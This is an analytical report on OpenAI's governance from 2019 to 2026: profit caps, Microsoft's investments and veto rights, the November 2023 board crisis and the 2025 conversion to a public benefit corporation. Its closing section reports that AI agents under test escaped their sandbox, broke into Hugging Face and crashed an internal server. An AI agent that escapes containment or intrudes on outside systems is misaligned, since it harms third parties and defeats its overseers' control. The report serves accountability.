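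Some people who worried about AI risk were encouraged. They reasoned that if building AGI safely would require a coalition with massive resources, and not just a clever idea, then a laboratory had to be able to grow without losing its purpose. One such view was that OpenAI had now managed two big transitions without much harm to safety.

This argument is weakest where it moves from "OpenAI needs money to matter" to "it is good that OpenAI matters". Another well-funded competitor could make other laboratories hurry, creating the race that OpenAI said in its Charter it wanted to avoid. The defenders had to trust that OpenAI would behave better than whoever would otherwise be ahead. Irpan trusted it, within limits, because it already had a team working on AGI safety.

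He considered what would happen if he was wrong about the timing. If AGI came soon, OpenAI would have needed the money. If it didn't, investors would lose theirs, the world would get some interesting research, and other speculative projects would have missed out on funding. He did not expect OpenAI to become another Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed after deceiving its investors, because its researchers would leave for other laboratories first. He concluded, "yeah okay, let's see where this goes".

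### What the staff said

Irpan read tweets about the change by current and former OpenAI employees. He gathered that there had been a lot of internal discussion, and everyone who spoke about it was cautiously in favour. He rightly warned of "obvious sampling biases", since an employee who thought the partnership was a mistake had little to gain by tweeting about it. Most of the staff would also now have a financial share in the company.

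Eleven months later, in February 2020, Hao published her investigation of OpenAI. She had spent three days at its office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews, speaking to current and former staff as well as outside experts and people close to the company. She concluded that there was "a misalignment between what the company publicly espouses" and what it did in private. In her account, competitiveness and growing pressure to find money had gradually weakened its ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration.

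Many current and former OpenAI employees would speak to a reporter only anonymously, some because they lacked permission and others because they feared retaliation. *OpenAI Under Fire* added that OpenAI was keeping some projects quiet, making employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbidding them to speak to the press. Under these restrictions, the friendly tweets of March 2019 are weak evidence of what the staff as a whole thought. The anonymous interviews have the opposite bias, because unhappy people have more reason to seek out a journalist. They show that some insiders, with much better information, had reached the same conclusion as the outside critics, but not how common those doubts were.

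According to Hao, the Charter was so sacred at OpenAI that employees' pay depended partly on how well they adhered to it, and Brockman recited it "like scripture". This could have been a real safeguard, since few companies tie pay to their principles. But it had managers judge who was faithful to the mission, so an employee who thought management had strayed from it would have taken a risk by saying so. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) observed that people can twist a religious text to fit a new story, which in OpenAI's case was the need to raise revenue.

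Musk, who was still paying the rent on OpenAI's offices, responded to the article by calling for transparency and regulation. Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism* reported that he also tweeted that his confidence in Dario Amodei, OpenAI's research director, "for safety is not high". The complaints Inverse reported were about the laboratory's secrecy and leadership, not the profit cap.

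Other readers thought Hao had been unfair. Subbarao Kambhampati, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who had criticised OpenAI in the past, felt that the article had the tone of a hit piece but no revelation to justify it. Hao did not report any case of an investor changing a research decision. Her evidence was about OpenAI's atmosphere and habits, and Irpan had described people fearing that kind of change. DeepLearning.AI took a middle position, writing that it would be happy to see OpenAI's employees and investors earn a great return but wanted AI organisations to share their research and keep hype to a minimum.

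### Criticisms that made predictions

Whether OpenAI broke its word in 2019, or still deserved to call itself a charity, depends on how one reads its 2015 promises, so later events could not settle either question. Several of the other criticisms, however, implied predictions.

The fear that the cap would not last proved correct. OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025 rather than raising it to 1,000 times for everyone, and so went further than anyone in Irpan's account had suggested. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, a hostile account of that restructuring, describes investors with "uncapped profit shares" and a nonprofit with a 26 per cent stake.

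TechCrunch guessed that a cap of 10 or 20 times might have been enough. Microsoft's deal in July 2019 gave that guess some support, since Microsoft accepted a cap of 20 times, although it also got commercial rights.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that people who acquired shares seven years earlier saw their value rise more than a hundredfold. This counts against the suspicion that 100-fold returns were a fantasy for attracting investors. Buyers did pay these prices, but the money for such sales comes from new investors and not from OpenAI's profits, so the claim that AGI would pay for everything remains unproven. Irpan had not foreseen this rise either. Both of his scenarios depended on whether AGI came soon, and neither had OpenAI growing rich on products in the meantime.

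Futurism correctly predicted that OpenAI would look for revenue, and little more than a year after the announcement the company was selling access to its models. Futurism's prediction that this would come at the mission's expense is much harder to check. OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether the sales were paying for the mission or undermining it.

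## The structure in use, from Microsoft's investment to the 2023 board crisis

In July 2019, four months after OpenAI announced the limited partnership, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it, with an option to add a second billion. In return, Microsoft received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing. Microsoft was the first party with real bargaining power to test the safeguards announced in March.

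The companies did not disclose the exact terms, and most of what is now public comes from Musk's lawsuit. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the suit and noted that the latest batch was a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

### What the first billion bought

Microsoft took some persuading. In early 2018 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". That March, after hearing of OpenAI's plans for a commercial arm, he asked colleagues whether the big donors knew about them. According to GeekWire's report from the trial, he testified in 2026 that he had been thinking of Reid Hoffman. Later in 2018, over dinner with Altman, Scott learned that Hoffman was investing in the new company.

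Scott changed his mind about investing when he looked into how far Microsoft trailed Google in training AI models. In June 2019 he told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Bill Gates that he "got very, very worried" about the gap. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own models. Nadella and Scott preferred to back OpenAI because they thought its work on large language models was the most promising approach.

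Microsoft accepted a cap of 20 times its investment, or $20 billion. In an email of 14 July, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

Hood also noticed what the cap left out. If OpenAI succeeded, she wrote, Microsoft would make far more from selling it computing power than from any capped return. The cap limited only what the partnership distributed to its owners. A cloud bill is a business expense, which OpenAI had to pay whether or not it ever made a profit. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, pointed out that week that some of the $1 billion might return to Microsoft in this way. By March 2025 Microsoft had taken in about $9.5 billion in direct revenue from the partnership, according to Michael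 Wetter, one of its corporate development executives, while OpenAI was still losing money. (Revenue is not profit, and Wetter put Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI at upwards of $100 billion.)

### A veto for the largest investor

Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake in the company. Microsoft also had the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not used it.

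According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, certain "Major Decisions" also needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the capital. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent of the capital, so it could block any of them by itself.

Brockman's answer and the memo are compatible because one concerns Microsoft's share of the business and the other its votes on major decisions. A partner's share of profit depended on the price it had paid and on what the staff and other holders received. Votes on major decisions depended on money contributed, and employees had contributed none. Microsoft could therefore own a minority of the business and still hold 85 per cent of these votes.

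The percentage also gives a rough size for the first round. If $1 billion was 85 per cent of the capital, everyone else had put in about $176 million, and the five early investors listed in Musk's exhibit account for $133 million of that. Scott remembered hearing in 2018 that OpenAI was raising $500 million, but it seems to have raised about a third of that, which helps explain why Microsoft could ask for a veto.

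Microsoft's veto over mergers could have mattered a great deal for the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI. In March OpenAI had said it was willing to merge with such a rival even if investors received nothing. From July it needed Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft stood to lose up to $20 billion from such a merger. OpenAI had not told the public about this veto. It could still have helped a rival without merging.

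Still, a veto did not give Microsoft control. Microsoft could have filled one seat on the nonprofit's board, but one director could not outvote the rest, order a release or set the research plan. In its 1998 hospital ruling, the IRS had drawn much the same distinction between blocking and controlling. Wetter acknowledged that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98 per cent of the capital and held effective approval rights over major transactions, but he testified that it had never rejected a request. That is mildly reassuring at best, since OpenAI had little reason to submit a plan it expected Microsoft to refuse.

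### From inventing technology to selling it

In March 2019 OpenAI had written that, for now, it would create more value by inventing technology than by making products. Under the Microsoft deal, OpenAI could still focus on inventing technology and leave Microsoft to sell it, but it now had a partner that would need something to sell.

In April 2020 the nonprofit amended its certificate of incorporation, replacing "open source" with "distribute" but keeping the ban on private gain. In its list of trial exhibits, The Verge labels the amended text as the articles filed in December 2015, but that must be a mistake, since OpenAI itself quotes the "open source" wording as the founding version.

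A company that charges for access to a model is distributing it but not open-sourcing it. That summer OpenAI began selling developers access to its models, and in September Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Under the old clause the board could have argued that open-sourcing GPT-3 was not "applicable", but the new clause made that argument unnecessary. No public document shows that the board had the licence in mind when it changed the clause, and OpenAI had been becoming less open since its 2018 Charter.

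Musk tweeted that Microsoft's GPT-3 licence seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. In a text the next month, Altman replied that OpenAI needed many billions of dollars to compete with DeepMind and that Microsoft was the way to get them "with the least compromise". He wrote that Microsoft had a copy of GPT-3 for its own products, but OpenAI could still release its work as it chose. In response to the complaint, Microsoft's executives discussed the perception that they were "effectively owning" OpenAI.

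In February 2021, during talks on a new investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft's negotiators that he was happy to move significantly from the term sheet and that his preference was "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Some of this was surely salesmanship. Investors in 2018, by contrast, had read that they should view their money in the spirit of a donation. The Microsoft deal closed in March 2021 for up to $2 billion, and the public did not learn of it until January 2023.

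By 2022, Microsoft's next investment depended on OpenAI's sales. Mira Murati, then vice president of applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her notes that the goal people cited most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see that figure to justify investing up to $10 billion more. Murati confirmed in her deposition that Altman had called the target important for continued funding from Microsoft. OpenAI expanded its sales operation.

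This is the best evidence for what the critics of 2019 had feared. Microsoft had no contractual right to demand revenue, but it could press for it by withholding the next $10 billion. The purple notice released OpenAI from any duty to make a profit for its existing investors, but it did not remove that leverage. It is harder to say whether this harmed the mission. Nobody has produced a document showing that OpenAI dropped a safety measure to reach the target, and the money paid for the research that OpenAI said its mission required.

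When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two of the nonprofit's directors, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, learned of it from screenshots on social media. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman described the launch as a research preview of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he conceded that he probably had not emailed the board about this release. ChatGPT's eventual importance was hard to foresee, but the board could hardly judge whether a product served the mission if it learned of the product when the public did.

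Microsoft was better informed about the plan to charge for ChatGPT. In January 2023 Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start. Altman said he hoped for the end of the month but was flexible, and asked what Nadella preferred. Nadella replied that sooner was best. The $20 subscription went on sale on 1 February.

### The caps from 2019 to 2023

OpenAI had said in 2019 that it expected later investors to accept lower multiples, and they did. In 2021 Altman said the cap was in "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new investments.

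The figures disclosed at the trial are consistent with his account. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo showing a return of $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion, according to GeekWire's report of Nadella's testimony. The $92 billion is better understood as a ceiling than as a goal, which is how Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) treats it, since Fortune's documents from 2023 give the same figure as the most Microsoft could make. Nadella told the jury that the return could just as easily have been zero.

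The memo, as reported, gives only the total, but the later caps can be estimated from it fairly closely. The 2019 investment accounts for $20 billion of the $92 billion, which leaves $72 billion for the $12 billion that Microsoft committed in 2021 and 2023, an average of 6 times the amount committed. If the 2021 multiple was anywhere from 1 to 9, the 2023 multiple must have been between 5.4 and 7. The table assumes 6 for both.

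| Investment | Amount | Cap | Most the investors could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | about $176 million | 100 times | about $17.6 billion |
| Microsoft, 2019 | $1 billion | 20 times | $20 billion |
| Microsoft, 2021 | up to $2 billion | about 6 times | about $12 billion |
| Microsoft, 2023 | $10 billion | about 6 times | about $60 billion |

OpenAI kept its promise about the multiples, but each new investor's cap added to the amount investors could receive before the nonprofit got its residual. Bass (2023) reports in *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* that Microsoft also supplied much of its investment as computing power on its own cloud service. If the contract valued that computing at customer prices, Microsoft could receive more than 6 times what it had spent.

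Two reports from 2023 describe Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits. In the documents Fortune obtained, Microsoft took 75 per cent of profits until it had recovered its investment. Bass's source said it would receive nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns, up to the cap. Both reports could be correct if the larger share came first. If "nearly half" means 49 per cent, Microsoft would recover its $13 billion once OpenAI, whose revenue in 2023 was $2 billion, had distributed about $17 billion. It would reach $92 billion once OpenAI had distributed about $179 billion in total.

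### A cap that grows by 20 per cent a year

The 2023 agreement contained one term that changed the nature of the limit. Press reports that year mentioned that a cap would rise by 20 per cent annually from 2025, and a footnote in Smith's memo confirmed it. The increase compounds:

cap after *n* increases = original cap × 1.2ⁿ

The judge's 2026 order applies the increase only to Microsoft's newest investment. But GeekWire reported testimony that the return could roughly double within four years, which fits better if the increase applied to the whole $92 billion. Both versions are below, in billions of dollars.

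| Number of increases | Cap on the 2023 investment | As a multiple | Microsoft's total, if only that cap rises | Microsoft's total, if every cap rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 6 | 92 | 92 |
| 1 | 72 | 7.2 | 104 | 110 |
| 4 | 124 | 12.4 | 156 | 191 |
| 10 | 372 | 37 | 404 | 570 |

After ten increases, the cap on the 2023 investment would be more than six times its original size. After sixteen, it would exceed 100 times the investment, the multiple OpenAI had offered investors in 2019, when it had no product and no revenue.

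Microsoft had an ordinary reason to ask for an annual increase in the cap, since a fixed cap loses value while investors wait. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, $60 billion paid after ten years is worth about $23 billion at the start. An increase of 10 per cent a year would have offset this loss. With an increase of 20 per cent a year, the cap after ten years is worth about $143 billion, discounted at the same rate, so the limit becomes looser the longer investors wait.

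The nonprofit faced the risk that the cap might rise faster than OpenAI could pay it off. The first increase added $12 billion to what Microsoft could collect, more than half of OpenAI's revenue for 2025, in a year when the company had no profit to distribute. The tenth would have added $62 billion. If Microsoft were still short of its cap by then, and only the newest cap had risen, OpenAI would have had to distribute more than $800 billion in total before Microsoft was paid off, compared with $179 billion under a fixed cap. Profits that grew much faster than 20 per cent a year would eventually have caught up, but with slower growth the nonprofit might have waited for ever for Microsoft to be paid off.

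Microsoft could also veto distributions, and an investor whose cap is growing has less reason to want a quick payout. There is no evidence that Microsoft planned to block one, and there were no distributions to block while OpenAI was losing money.

### The reorganisation of January 2023

OpenAI restructured the company for the new investment. It formed OpenAI Global, LLC, on 28 December 2022. On 23 January 2023, the day Microsoft announced its investment, OpenAI converted OpenAI LP into a limited liability company named OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which now sat under OpenAI Global. The partnership had lasted a little over four years from its registration.

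| Entity | Who owned or controlled it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc., the charity | Its own board |
| OpenAI GP, L.L.C., the managing company | The charity |
| A holding company | Owned by employees and other investors, controlled by the managing company |
| OpenAI Global, LLC, the new capped-profit company | Owned by the holding company (majority) and Microsoft (minority), controlled by the managing company |
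| OpenAI OpCo, LLC, formerly OpenAI LP | OpenAI Global |

A limited liability company has members and managers instead of a partnership's limited and general partners. The purple notice was still in force, so the charity had as much control on paper as before. The main change was where people held their interests. Microsoft invested directly in the capped-profit company, while most others held interests in the entity above it.

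### Did the 2023 deal remove the caps?

Musk argued in court that the 2023 investment removed the profit caps, and that until then OpenAI's breach of trust was not complete, or he was at least unaware of it, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI had told the same court in April 2025 that the capped-profit structure "remains in place today".

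Musk sued in August 2024. A claim for breach of charitable trust had to be brought within three years, so he needed a wrong that he could not have discovered before August 2021. The 2019 partnership was too early. Microsoft's second investment, which closed in March 2021, was less clear-cut because it was not disclosed until 2023, although in October 2020 Altman had asked Musk for advice about a further Microsoft investment. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted the jury to see one continuous structure that Musk had known about from the start.

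OpenAI was literally correct that Microsoft's returns were capped. Two weeks before the deal, Fortune (2023) was still reporting that investors' returns were limited to a set multiple, and on the day of the deal Bass described a predetermined cap on Microsoft's returns. Smith's memo is stronger evidence because, as Microsoft's president, he had no reason to show his own board a maximum that did not exist. The October 2025 restructuring removed Microsoft's caps.

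Musk could have made a better argument, that the caps had stopped working as limits. A limit of $92 billion that could pass $400 billion in ten years would constrain Microsoft only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in the world. Hood had said something similar about a limit of $20 billion. But some critics had already made that complaint in 2019, so it would not have helped Musk meet the deadline. The jury decided the case on timing and never considered what had happened to the caps.

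### November 2023 as a test of control

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". He returned to the job five days later. This report does not cover the reasons for the dismissal, only what each party had the power to do under the 2019 structure.

The board's legal power worked as written. Four of its six members (Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo), the smallest possible majority, dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They neither needed nor sought anyone else's permission. Murati, whom they had chosen as interim chief executive, phoned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. Microsoft had by then committed $13 billion, but its veto over major decisions did not cover the choice of a chief executive. Sutskever almost certainly had a large financial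 stake in the company, so the vote was not decided even by the kind of interest that the 2019 voting rules guarded against.

Brockman resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted the two dismissed men to express loyalty and say they would quit. By Monday, 745 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. Because employees had signed the purple notice, they had few grounds to sue a board that put their stakes at risk, but no contract could stop them from resigning.

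Microsoft made the threat believable. On Saturday evening its lawyers had the papers ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and on Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. The company estimated that absorbing OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion, or about $32 million per employee, to match their pay and the equity they had not yet earned. Nadella said in his deposition that this was not his preferred outcome, and that the worst one would have been for them all to join a competitor. He had handed much of Microsoft's core AI development to OpenAI, and this dependence gave Microsoft influence but also left it exposed to a board it could not outvote.

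The employees' loyalty is hard to separate from their financial interests. They began offering to resign before Microsoft had made any public offer, which suggests loyalty. But many of them were also about to sell units in a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal had put that sale in doubt. OpenAI had introduced equity in 2019 to recruit and keep staff. By 2023, that equity also gave them a strong reason to resist a board that seemed willing to sacrifice the company's value.

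Microsoft's part in choosing the new directors is the evidence hardest to reconcile with the nonprofit's independence. Altman texted Nadella to ask whether candidates would be acceptable. Nadella rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist who had been on Amazon's board. Nadella testified that he objected to their ties to Microsoft's competitors, that OpenAI's people had asked for his opinion, and that the board could have ignored it. GeekWire called the exchange "closer to a shadow veto".

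Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Smith thought it "too risky" to let Altman's future depend on the economist Larry Summers, whom he found clever but mercurial, but Summers joined the board anyway. So did Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, while D'Angelo kept his seat. Toner and McCauley left the board. Altman and Brockman did not regain their seats, and Altman had to accept an internal investigation. Still, a charity's directors are supposed to serve its purpose, and OpenAI's largest outside investor was screening them in advance. When the terms were nearly settled, Altman thanked the Microsoft executives and promised "a long-term configuration you can really depend on". Meyer (2023) called the outcome "pretty ideal for Microsoft" in the title of his article.

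Every organisation depends on its staff, and a hospital's trustees would also struggle to dismiss a director if 97 per cent of the doctors threatened to follow. But OpenAI had asked its board to do harder things than other charities ask of theirs. The board might have to withhold a profitable system, declare that AGI had arrived and so end Microsoft's access to new models, or stop competing and help a rival. Each decision would have cost employees and investors far more than a change of chief executive, and would have needed the staff's cooperation.

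The investigation concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI announced new directors at the same time, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, whom Nadella had suggested during the crisis.

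## The removal of the caps and the court case, 2024 to 2026

The capped-profit structure lasted almost two years after the board crisis, but OpenAI had agreed to give it up long before it ended. In the autumn of 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion and reportedly promised the investors that it would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) within two years. Transformer reported that OpenAI would have to repay the money with 9 per cent interest if it missed that deadline.

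In February 2022, before the crisis, Altman sent Microsoft a plan to restructure OpenAI as it became "a more commercial effort". One aim, which the judge in Musk's lawsuit quoted in her January 2026 order (available on FindLaw), was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". This was the risk that the nonprofit might lose its tax exemption by doing too much for private investors. OpenAI was now citing tax law, which in 2019 had been a reason to keep the nonprofit in control, as a reason to end that control.

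### The price of the nonprofit's rights

A charity cannot give its property away for private gain, so the nonprofit had to be paid for what it would lose. In late 2024 OpenAI reportedly planned to give the nonprofit shares worth about $37.5 billion, or 24 per cent of the company, which investors then valued at $157 billion.

Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether that was fair, because the nonprofit's exact rights were not public. Transformer found that even valuation experts could not tell whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. If the nonprofit was entitled to at most half of future profits, as Rose Chan Loui had inferred from its tax return, its financial interest was worth up to $78.5 billion.

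That sum left out the power to run the company. Karen Blackistone, a lawyer at an investment firm, told Transformer that the law did not require a separate payment for control. Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, both at UCLA, thought the nonprofit had to be paid for everything of value it gave up, including control. The investors demanded their money back unless control changed hands, so they evidently thought control was worth something, which supports the two professors on that point.

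The nonprofit's directors were supposed to bargain on its behalf, but Chan Loui doubted that they would bargain hard, since the people who had tried to slow the company down had left the board. She thought the best the nonprofit could hope for was to "take the money and run".

### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The company would still become a public benefit corporation and remove its profit caps. Altman said the caps had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies", as quoted in Not For Private Gain.

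His reasoning follows from the original case for the caps, which was that one company might capture an enormous share of the gains from AGI. If several companies reach AGI at about the same time, they have to compete on price. Customers then keep more of the gains, and no company earns profits as large as those the caps were meant to limit.

This explains why removing the caps might do little harm, but not why investors wanted them gone, since a cap they didn't expect to reach would cost them little. A better explanation is that the newer caps were far lower than 100 times. An investor who bought in at a valuation of $157 billion with a cap of 6 times, Microsoft's multiple in 2023, would have reached it when OpenAI was worth about $940 billion. By 2026 the company was close to that value, even with several strong competitors. Altman also wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars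 and might eventually need trillions, which meant attracting investors who had no interest in an unusual contract.

The argument also depends on a forecast that no one company will pull far ahead. The caps would have mattered most if one did, and Altman gave no reason in his letter to think that this had become impossible. Not For Private Gain objected that dropping the caps would hand "potentially extraordinary future wealth and power" to investors at the public's expense.

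Investors took the reversal calmly. SoftBank had put in $30 billion with the right to take back $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an investigation in the newsletter Obsolete, quotes SoftBank's finance chief as saying that from the company's point of view "nothing has really changed".

### The coalition's objections and OpenAI's answers

Not For Private Gain told the attorneys general that same month that the nonprofit would have much weaker control over a PBC than it already had over the company. The operating agreement required the company's managers to put the mission ahead of profit, whereas a PBC's directors would have to balance the two, even if the nonprofit had appointed them. The nonprofit could dismiss directors who chose profit, but their replacements would have the same legal duty and might have to make the same choice.

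The nonprofit would also lose the power to manage the company. It ran the existing company through a subsidiary, but a controlling shareholder mostly elects and removes directors. That would weaken the attorneys general, whose authority reached the company only through the nonprofit's board. Large shareholders could still sue, but the coalition knew of no reported case in which anyone had enforced a PBC's public purpose since Delaware created the form.

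OpenAI's lawyers had set out their position in a 13-page letter to California's attorney general on 15 May. They confirmed that the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors, which had been uncertain until then. They also wrote that the nonprofit would get a substantial shareholding and access to the company's technology and staff, and that the PBC would follow the nonprofit's mission and remain under its control, "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise does today". Many potential investors, they wrote, had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the old structure.

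Obsolete wrote that the last claim contradicted earlier reports that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed. Both could be true, since a round can attract more money than it needs while other investors stay away. The comparison with the existing company is harder to defend, because the lawyers conceded in the same letter that a PBC's directors must weigh shareholders' interests, which the nonprofit's board did not have to do.

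The letter also linked critics of the plan to Musk and other competitors. Not For Private Gain replied that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from one. Tyler Whitmer, one of its lawyers, welcomed the power to dismiss directors but called it "a far cry" from the direct control the nonprofit would give up.

As a remedy, the coalition proposed that OpenAI write the old rule that the mission came before profit into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and give the nonprofit the power to dismiss executives as well as directors. The attorneys general obtained part of this in October.

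### The recapitalisation of October 2025

OpenAI announced on 28 October 2025 that it had completed the change. The company became OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Investors, employees and the Foundation exchanged their old interests for ordinary shares, which rise in value together with no cap. The Foundation received about 26 per cent, worth roughly $130 billion, and Microsoft about 27 per cent. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent.

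The Foundation's percentage was barely higher than in the reported plan of 2024, but the company had more than tripled in value, and the Foundation now kept the right to choose the company's directors. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later. According to OpenAI, the Foundation will get "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares will increase with the price. OpenAI did not publish the formula for calculating that number.

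| | Capped-profit company | OpenAI Group PBC |
|---|---|---|
| What the nonprofit receives | Everything left after all caps | About 26 per cent of the shares at closing, plus the warrant |
| What investors can earn | Up to a negotiated cap | No limit |
| Duty of those running the company | Mission ahead of profit in every decision | Balance mission and shareholders, except on safety and security, where only the mission counts |
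| The nonprofit's power | Managed the company through a subsidiary | Appoints and removes directors, and must approve certain major changes |
| Directors' conflicts of interest | Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold stakes, and they could not vote on payouts | A majority of the company's directors must be independent |
| The Charter | Ranked above profit in the contracts | The company must publish it as the principles for carrying out the mission |

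The exception for safety and security appears in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). On those subjects the directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The company had to put this rule in its certificate of incorporation, where it binds directors more firmly than a private contract among investors would. But the memorandum doesn't define safety and security. The phrase clearly covers a decision to delay a dangerous model, but it might not cover a decision to merge with a rival under the Charter's promise to stop competing.

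The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds for release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot join the board. All the Foundation's other directors sat on both boards at first, so OpenAI promised that within a year at least one more director would serve only on the Foundation's board.

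The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. While the Foundation holds these shares, the company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the business or create other shares that carry votes for directors. The Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control, which gives the attorney general time to go to court but no power to veto the change.

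The company must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, and supply the Foundation with staff and technology free of charge. If the two disagree about how much the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

Delaware's attorney general obtained nearly all the same terms as California's. In return, neither office objected to the restructuring. California's promise not to object relied on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The memorandum contains no valuation of the rights the nonprofit gave up, so the 2024 question of what it was owed was never publicly answered.

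### When the caps would have paid more

A simple example shows what the nonprofit exchanged. Suppose that someone buys the whole of OpenAI for cash and the company immediately pays the money out to its owners. Under the old structure the nonprofit would receive whatever remained after everyone else had reached their caps. Under the new one it would receive 26 per cent. The two amounts are equal when

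sale price = total of all caps ÷ 0.74

The total of the caps is uncertain. OpenAI's witness put it "north of $250 billion", a figure that probably dates from 2023. If the $6.6 billion raised in 2024 and SoftBank's $30 billion had come with caps of 6 times the investment, they would have added about $220 billion, for a total near $500 billion. Microsoft's newest cap would also have kept growing by 20 per cent a year, reaching about $924 billion on its own by January 2039. The table therefore uses three totals, with all amounts in billions of dollars.

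| Sale price | 26 per cent of the shares | Residual if caps total 250 | Residual if caps total 500 | Residual if caps total 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 130 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| 852 | 222 | 602 | 352 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 520 | 1,750 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,600 | 9,750 | 9,500 | 9,000 |
| **Caps pay more above** | | **338** | **676** | **1,351** |

The example assumes that the Foundation's percentage never falls, that OpenAI has no debts, and that the nonprofit gets nothing until every cap is reached. It also ignores the warrant. If OpenAI issued no more shares, the warrant would matter only if the company were worth more than about $5 trillion, ten times its October 2025 value. At $10 trillion, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's holding from 26 per cent to at least 90 per cent to give it as much as the nonprofit would have received under the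 caps.

At the October 2025 value of $500 billion, the nonprofit either lost $120 billion by the exchange or gained $130 billion, depending on whether the caps added up to $250 billion or $500 billion. At very high values it loses in either case, because above the break-even point it would have kept all of each extra dollar under the caps and now keeps 26 cents.

Assuming a cash sale makes the old structure look better than it was. OpenAI was losing money, and under the caps the nonprofit might have waited decades for a payment, whereas the Foundation can sell some of its shares or borrow against them now. OpenAI could also argue that the company would never have grown so large with capped investors. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, which makes a 26 per cent holding worth $222 billion. With caps totalling $250 billion, a capped OpenAI would have had to reach a value of $472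 billion to leave the nonprofit as much. The exchange made the nonprofit much richer in the near term but took away most of what it would have received if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful, which was the outcome the caps were designed for.

### The coalition's review of September 2026

Eleven months after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain (2026) examined 20 commitments that OpenAI had made to the two states. It rated five as kept, eight as presumably kept, three as possible breaches and one as only partly met. It could not yet judge the remaining three.

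One possible breach concerned the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The coalition did not know whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warnings.

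The incident is good evidence of poor supervision but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the rule, which restricts what directors may consider. A board could consider only the mission and still misjudge a test. Showing a breach would require records of why OpenAI kept going, and those are not public.

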